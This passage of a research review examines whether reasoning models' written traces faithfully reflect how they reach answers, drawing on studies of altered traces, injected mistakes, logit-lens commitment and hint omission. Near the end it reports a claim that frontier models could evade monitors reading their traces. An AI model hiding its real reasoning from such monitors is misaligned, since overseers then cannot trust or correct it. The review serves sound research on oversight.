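
For most of the models, writing an explanation changed about 30% of the answers. In one example, QwQ-32B had to choose one of four percentages in a question about Tunisia, and the altered trace ended with option B, 39%. The model chose B when it had to answer immediately, but when it could explain first, it wrote that 39% or higher didn't fit the data and chose A, 24%. The explanation contradicted the trace, but it probably helped produce the answer.

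The term "draft reliance" is misleading. Xiong and colleagues take a score of 1 to mean that the trace alone determined the answer, but a model that ignored the trace would also score 1, because it would give the same answer with or without an explanation. QwQ-32B has the highest reliance in the table and the lowest consistency. It usually gave the same answer both times, but that answer usually wasn't the one at the end of the altered trace.

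Low consistency is ambiguous too. Suppose the reasoning in a trace leads to 4 for a cell, and a researcher adds "so this is 5" at the end. A model that answers 4 may have ignored the trace, or it may have used everything except the last line. The GPQA results for R1-32B suggest that the content of the trace matters. When the model wrote an explanation before answering, its answer matched the changed conclusion 17% of the time if only the conclusion was changed, and 43% of the time if the change came with an argument.

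These tests would be harder to interpret on puzzles because several sound arguments often lead to the same digit. If a researcher deleted the argument from the top-left box, the model could still find the 4 from row 2 and column 3. The model might have used the box argument originally and switched only after it was deleted, so an unchanged digit wouldn't prove that the model had ignored that argument. The ranked lists in Hao and colleagues' experiment avoid this problem and give clearer evidence that traces influence answers.

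### Right answers after wrong traces

A model can also reach the right answer after a trace that ends in the wrong one. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, had GPT-5 write an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, for each maths problem in a set. They put the mistake at the start of the trace and let the model being tested continue. In one example, R1-32B carried the mistake through its trace and ended with $20, but then gave the correct final answer, $18.

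On altered problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, the three R1 models gave the right answer after a wrong trace in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the mistake in the trace in fewer than 6%. On a harder set, they gave the right answer after a wrong trace in 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B recovered within the trace more often, in 42.7% of the altered GSM8K problems. In another 20.1%, it recovered only in the final answer.

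The models also reached right answers after wrong traces on new, unpublished problems, so memorising answers from public test sets can't fully explain the results. Some right answers still appeared when the researchers hid the question and left only the faulty trace, so the models weren't always ignoring the trace and solving the problem again. In those cases the model must have taken the facts of the problem from the trace without accepting its conclusion.

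Without injected mistakes, this pattern occurred in at most 1.9% of problems for any model. Phan and colleagues call that a recovery rate, but most of the traces had no mistake to recover from. R1-8B's traces reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of the GSM8K problems, and the model answered about 11% of those correctly, which is still far below 55%. Part of the difference may arise because models tend to make their own mistakes on problems they find hard, whereas the researchers injected mistakes into easy ones too. The result is good evidence that an answer can differ from the trace's conclusion, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary puzzle solving.

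### Training on the wrong traces

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* tests whether a trace has to be about the right problem for the model to answer correctly. Its models learned from synthetic maths problems, such as counting the organs in a salt marsh's manatees. For one set of models, the researchers paired each training problem with the trace from a different problem. These models wrote traces about quantities that weren't in the question, and none of the traces passed a formal check. The models still correctly answered 82% of problems that were no longer than those in training.

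A model trained to answer without any trace got 87.6%, so that figure is less strange than it sounds. Many of the problems were short enough to solve without written working. The models with swapped traces solved nearly every problem that needed up to four operations, but only 20% of those that needed 15. On problems longer than those in training, they got 16% to 17%, compared with about 15% for always answering zero. Models trained on valid traces solved 83% of problems with 20 operations.

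A third set of models learned from traces whose opening sentences were scrambled. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled, a model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model without traces. Its traces helped it solve more problems even though they never passed the check.

When a model trained on valid traces correctly answered the hardest problems, which had 23 operations, 31.6% of its traces were invalid. About half of the invalid traces contained no faulty arithmetic or undefined names, so the checker found their errors only by comparing the quantities in each step with those the problem required.

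These were small models, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, and the paper warns against extending its results directly to leading systems. The contrast between short and long problems probably carries over to puzzles in some form. If a Sudoku cell has only one possible digit on the starting grid, a model may be able to fill it without any written working, so the reason in the trace might not be how it found the digit. A forcing chain through ten cells would be much harder to complete without written working.

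### When does the model settle on an answer?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined the internal activity of nine open-weight models at each step of the trace. They used the logit lens, which converts that activity into probabilities for what the model might write next. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the trace had mentioned that answer yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps, averaged over seven kinds of task.

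One of those tasks, logical deduction, resembles a small zebra puzzle, since the model has to work out the order of several objects from clues. Agreement there averaged about 72%, with individual models between 49% and 87%. The study included three pairs of models with the same architecture, where one of each pair had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. On logical deduction, agreement was lower for the R1-trained model every time:

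| Size | Qwen2.5 | R1-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 87% | 78% |
| 14B | 70% | 49% |
| 32B | 83% | 54% |

Across all seven tasks, the effect of R1 training was mixed, so this may be particular to logical deduction.

Of the mismatches that Li and colleagues detected, 58% were steps where the reasoning in the trace continued but the probability of the answer hardly changed. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. So these steps were mostly unnecessary for the answer. They may still have accurately reflected what the model was doing, because a model that finds a 4 early and then checks it will also write steps that don't change the result.

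The measure is rough. In a question with only a few options, a threshold of 0.3 may be little better than chance, although the results were stable for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. The method tracks only the correct answer, so it misses cases where the model has committed to a wrong one. It also counts the answer as stated as soon as it appears in the trace, even if the trace only raises it as a possibility. A 6×6 Sudoku with 10 starting digits would be even harder to study this way, because the model may settle on the other 26 digits at different times.

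### Does leaving something out make a trace unfaithful?

Many studies call a trace unfaithful if a hint changed the model's answer and the trace doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses unfaithful traces with incomplete ones. A model's computation has many parts that run at once, and any written account of it has to leave some out. A trace could omit the hint and still report other things that contributed to the answer.

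To test this, they gave models multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions with a hint at a wrong or different answer, such as a professor's opinion, a line of metadata, or black squares marking an option. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the traces from three small models were unfaithful. The researchers then tested the same traces in other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In another, they made the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For every task and type of hint, the unlearning test found a step that mattered in at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces it could assess.

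They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. Suppose n of its replies switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen replies mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. With the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. With the other hints, the small models' scores barely rose.

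This is weak evidence for faithfulness. The score rises with the number of attempts, k, whenever some replies mention the hint and others don't. A model that mentioned the hint in one reply out of ten would score roughly 80% with 16 attempts, but a user usually sees only one reply. The results show that some models can mention the hint, but they don't show that a trace without it is merely incomplete.

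The better evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. It can act directly, or it can change the trace, which then changes the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer, given question x and trace c, and let x_h and c_h be the question with the hint and the trace that the model wrote after seeing it. Averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

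indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

As a made-up example, suppose the model has a 10% probability of giving the hinted answer without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the trace written without it raises the probability to 30%. Leaving the hint out but using the trace written with it raises the probability from 10% to 50%. The hint's direct effect is then 20 percentage points, and its indirect effect through the trace is 40.

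For the professor's hint, the indirect effect through the trace was reliably different from zero for all three small models on every task, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. Those traces therefore influenced the answer and didn't just justify it afterward. The larger reasoning model Qwen-3-32B also showed an indirect effect on one of its two tasks. With the metadata hint, however, its traces made the hinted answer less likely, so the direction of the influence can vary.

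Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission alone doesn't make the rest of a trace false. Their judge was poor at deciding whether a trace mentioned the hint (36% precision, 31% recall), but two of the main comparisons held up when they kept only traces containing none of the hint's words. However, a puzzle trace can influence the answer and still leave out the reason a user most needs to know. If someone told the model that a cell was a 4, and the model then wrote an argument about the top-left box, that argument might make the model more likely to answer 4, but a user would be wrong to conclude that the model had found the digit unaided.

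### Can another model use the trace?

A trace written by one model can help another solve the same puzzle, which suggests that it contains useful information and that other models can read it. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tested this on ZebraLogic's puzzles, among other tasks. They gave traces from three stronger models to four weaker ones working on the same puzzles. On their own, the stronger models solved between 80% and 96% of the puzzles and the weaker ones between 8% and 62%. With a complete trace, the weaker models came within 3.6 percentage points of the stronger ones on average, and some of the remaining gap came from answers in the wrong format.

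Copying could explain much of that, since a complete trace usually contains the solution. So the researchers cut each trace into ten parts and revealed them one at a time. In one condition, the weaker model had to answer immediately from what it had seen. In the other, it could continue the reasoning first. The table describes the point at which it first got the puzzle right:

| | Had to answer immediately | Could continue reasoning |
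|---|---|---|
| Share of the solution already in the trace, on average | 82.8% | 37.7% |
| First success came before the full solution appeared | 40.1% | 77.1% |

The weaker models mostly needed the solution spelled out when they had to answer immediately, but they often succeeded with well under half of it when they could continue, which suggests that they built on the partial traces. This is direct evidence from logic puzzles that models can use the ordinary content of a trace, and it counts against the idea that the words are arbitrary.

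The study doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning in a trace from the effect of the values it contains. A zebra puzzle with a third of its answers filled in is easier to solve, even if the first model guessed those answers. Cheng and colleagues could have tested for this by giving the weaker models the same values without any reasoning. The strongest of the four weaker models also solved 62% of the puzzles on its own, so some of the early successes may have had little to do with the trace.

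The researchers don't claim that the traces are faithful. A useful trace shows what the second model can do with the text, but the first model may have used that text differently or not at all.

### How far do these results reach?

Researchers disagree about what such findings mean. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati, who co-wrote *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, compares traces to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that "the model is reasoning like a human would". The evidence doesn't fully support either view. Scrambling 30% of the training sentences cut accuracy on 15-operation problems from 99% to 75%, so the words did matter. But models also corrected mistakes without writing the correction down, and kept writing after their answer had stopped changing.

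Nearly all of this evidence comes from small or medium-sized open-weight models, because the tests require access to the raw trace and often to the model's internal activity. According to OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, models of its class could evade monitors that read their traces, but the evidence for this comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to do so.

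### What can a match or a mismatch tell a reader?

A match supports the claim that the explanation accurately repeats what the model wrote while solving the puzzle, and rules out an explanation invented afterwards with no connection to the written working. To support the claim that the model chose 4 for the reason it gave, we also need evidence that the written reason affected the digit. That evidence is stronger if the model fails the puzzle when it can't write a trace, and if changing that particular reason changes the digit.

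If the explanation doesn't match the trace, it isn't an accurate report of the written working. It may still be a sound proof. It may even describe how the model reached its answer better than the trace does, for example when the model corrects a mistake only after the trace has ended or works out a new answer while explaining. If the model printed the grid before the explanation, the explanation could still happen to describe how the model found the answer, but it would be poor evidence of that.

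An explanation may be presented as an account of how the model found the digit, not just why the digit fits. If such an explanation doesn't match the trace, at least one of them is an incomplete or false account of what the model did, but comparing them can't show which.
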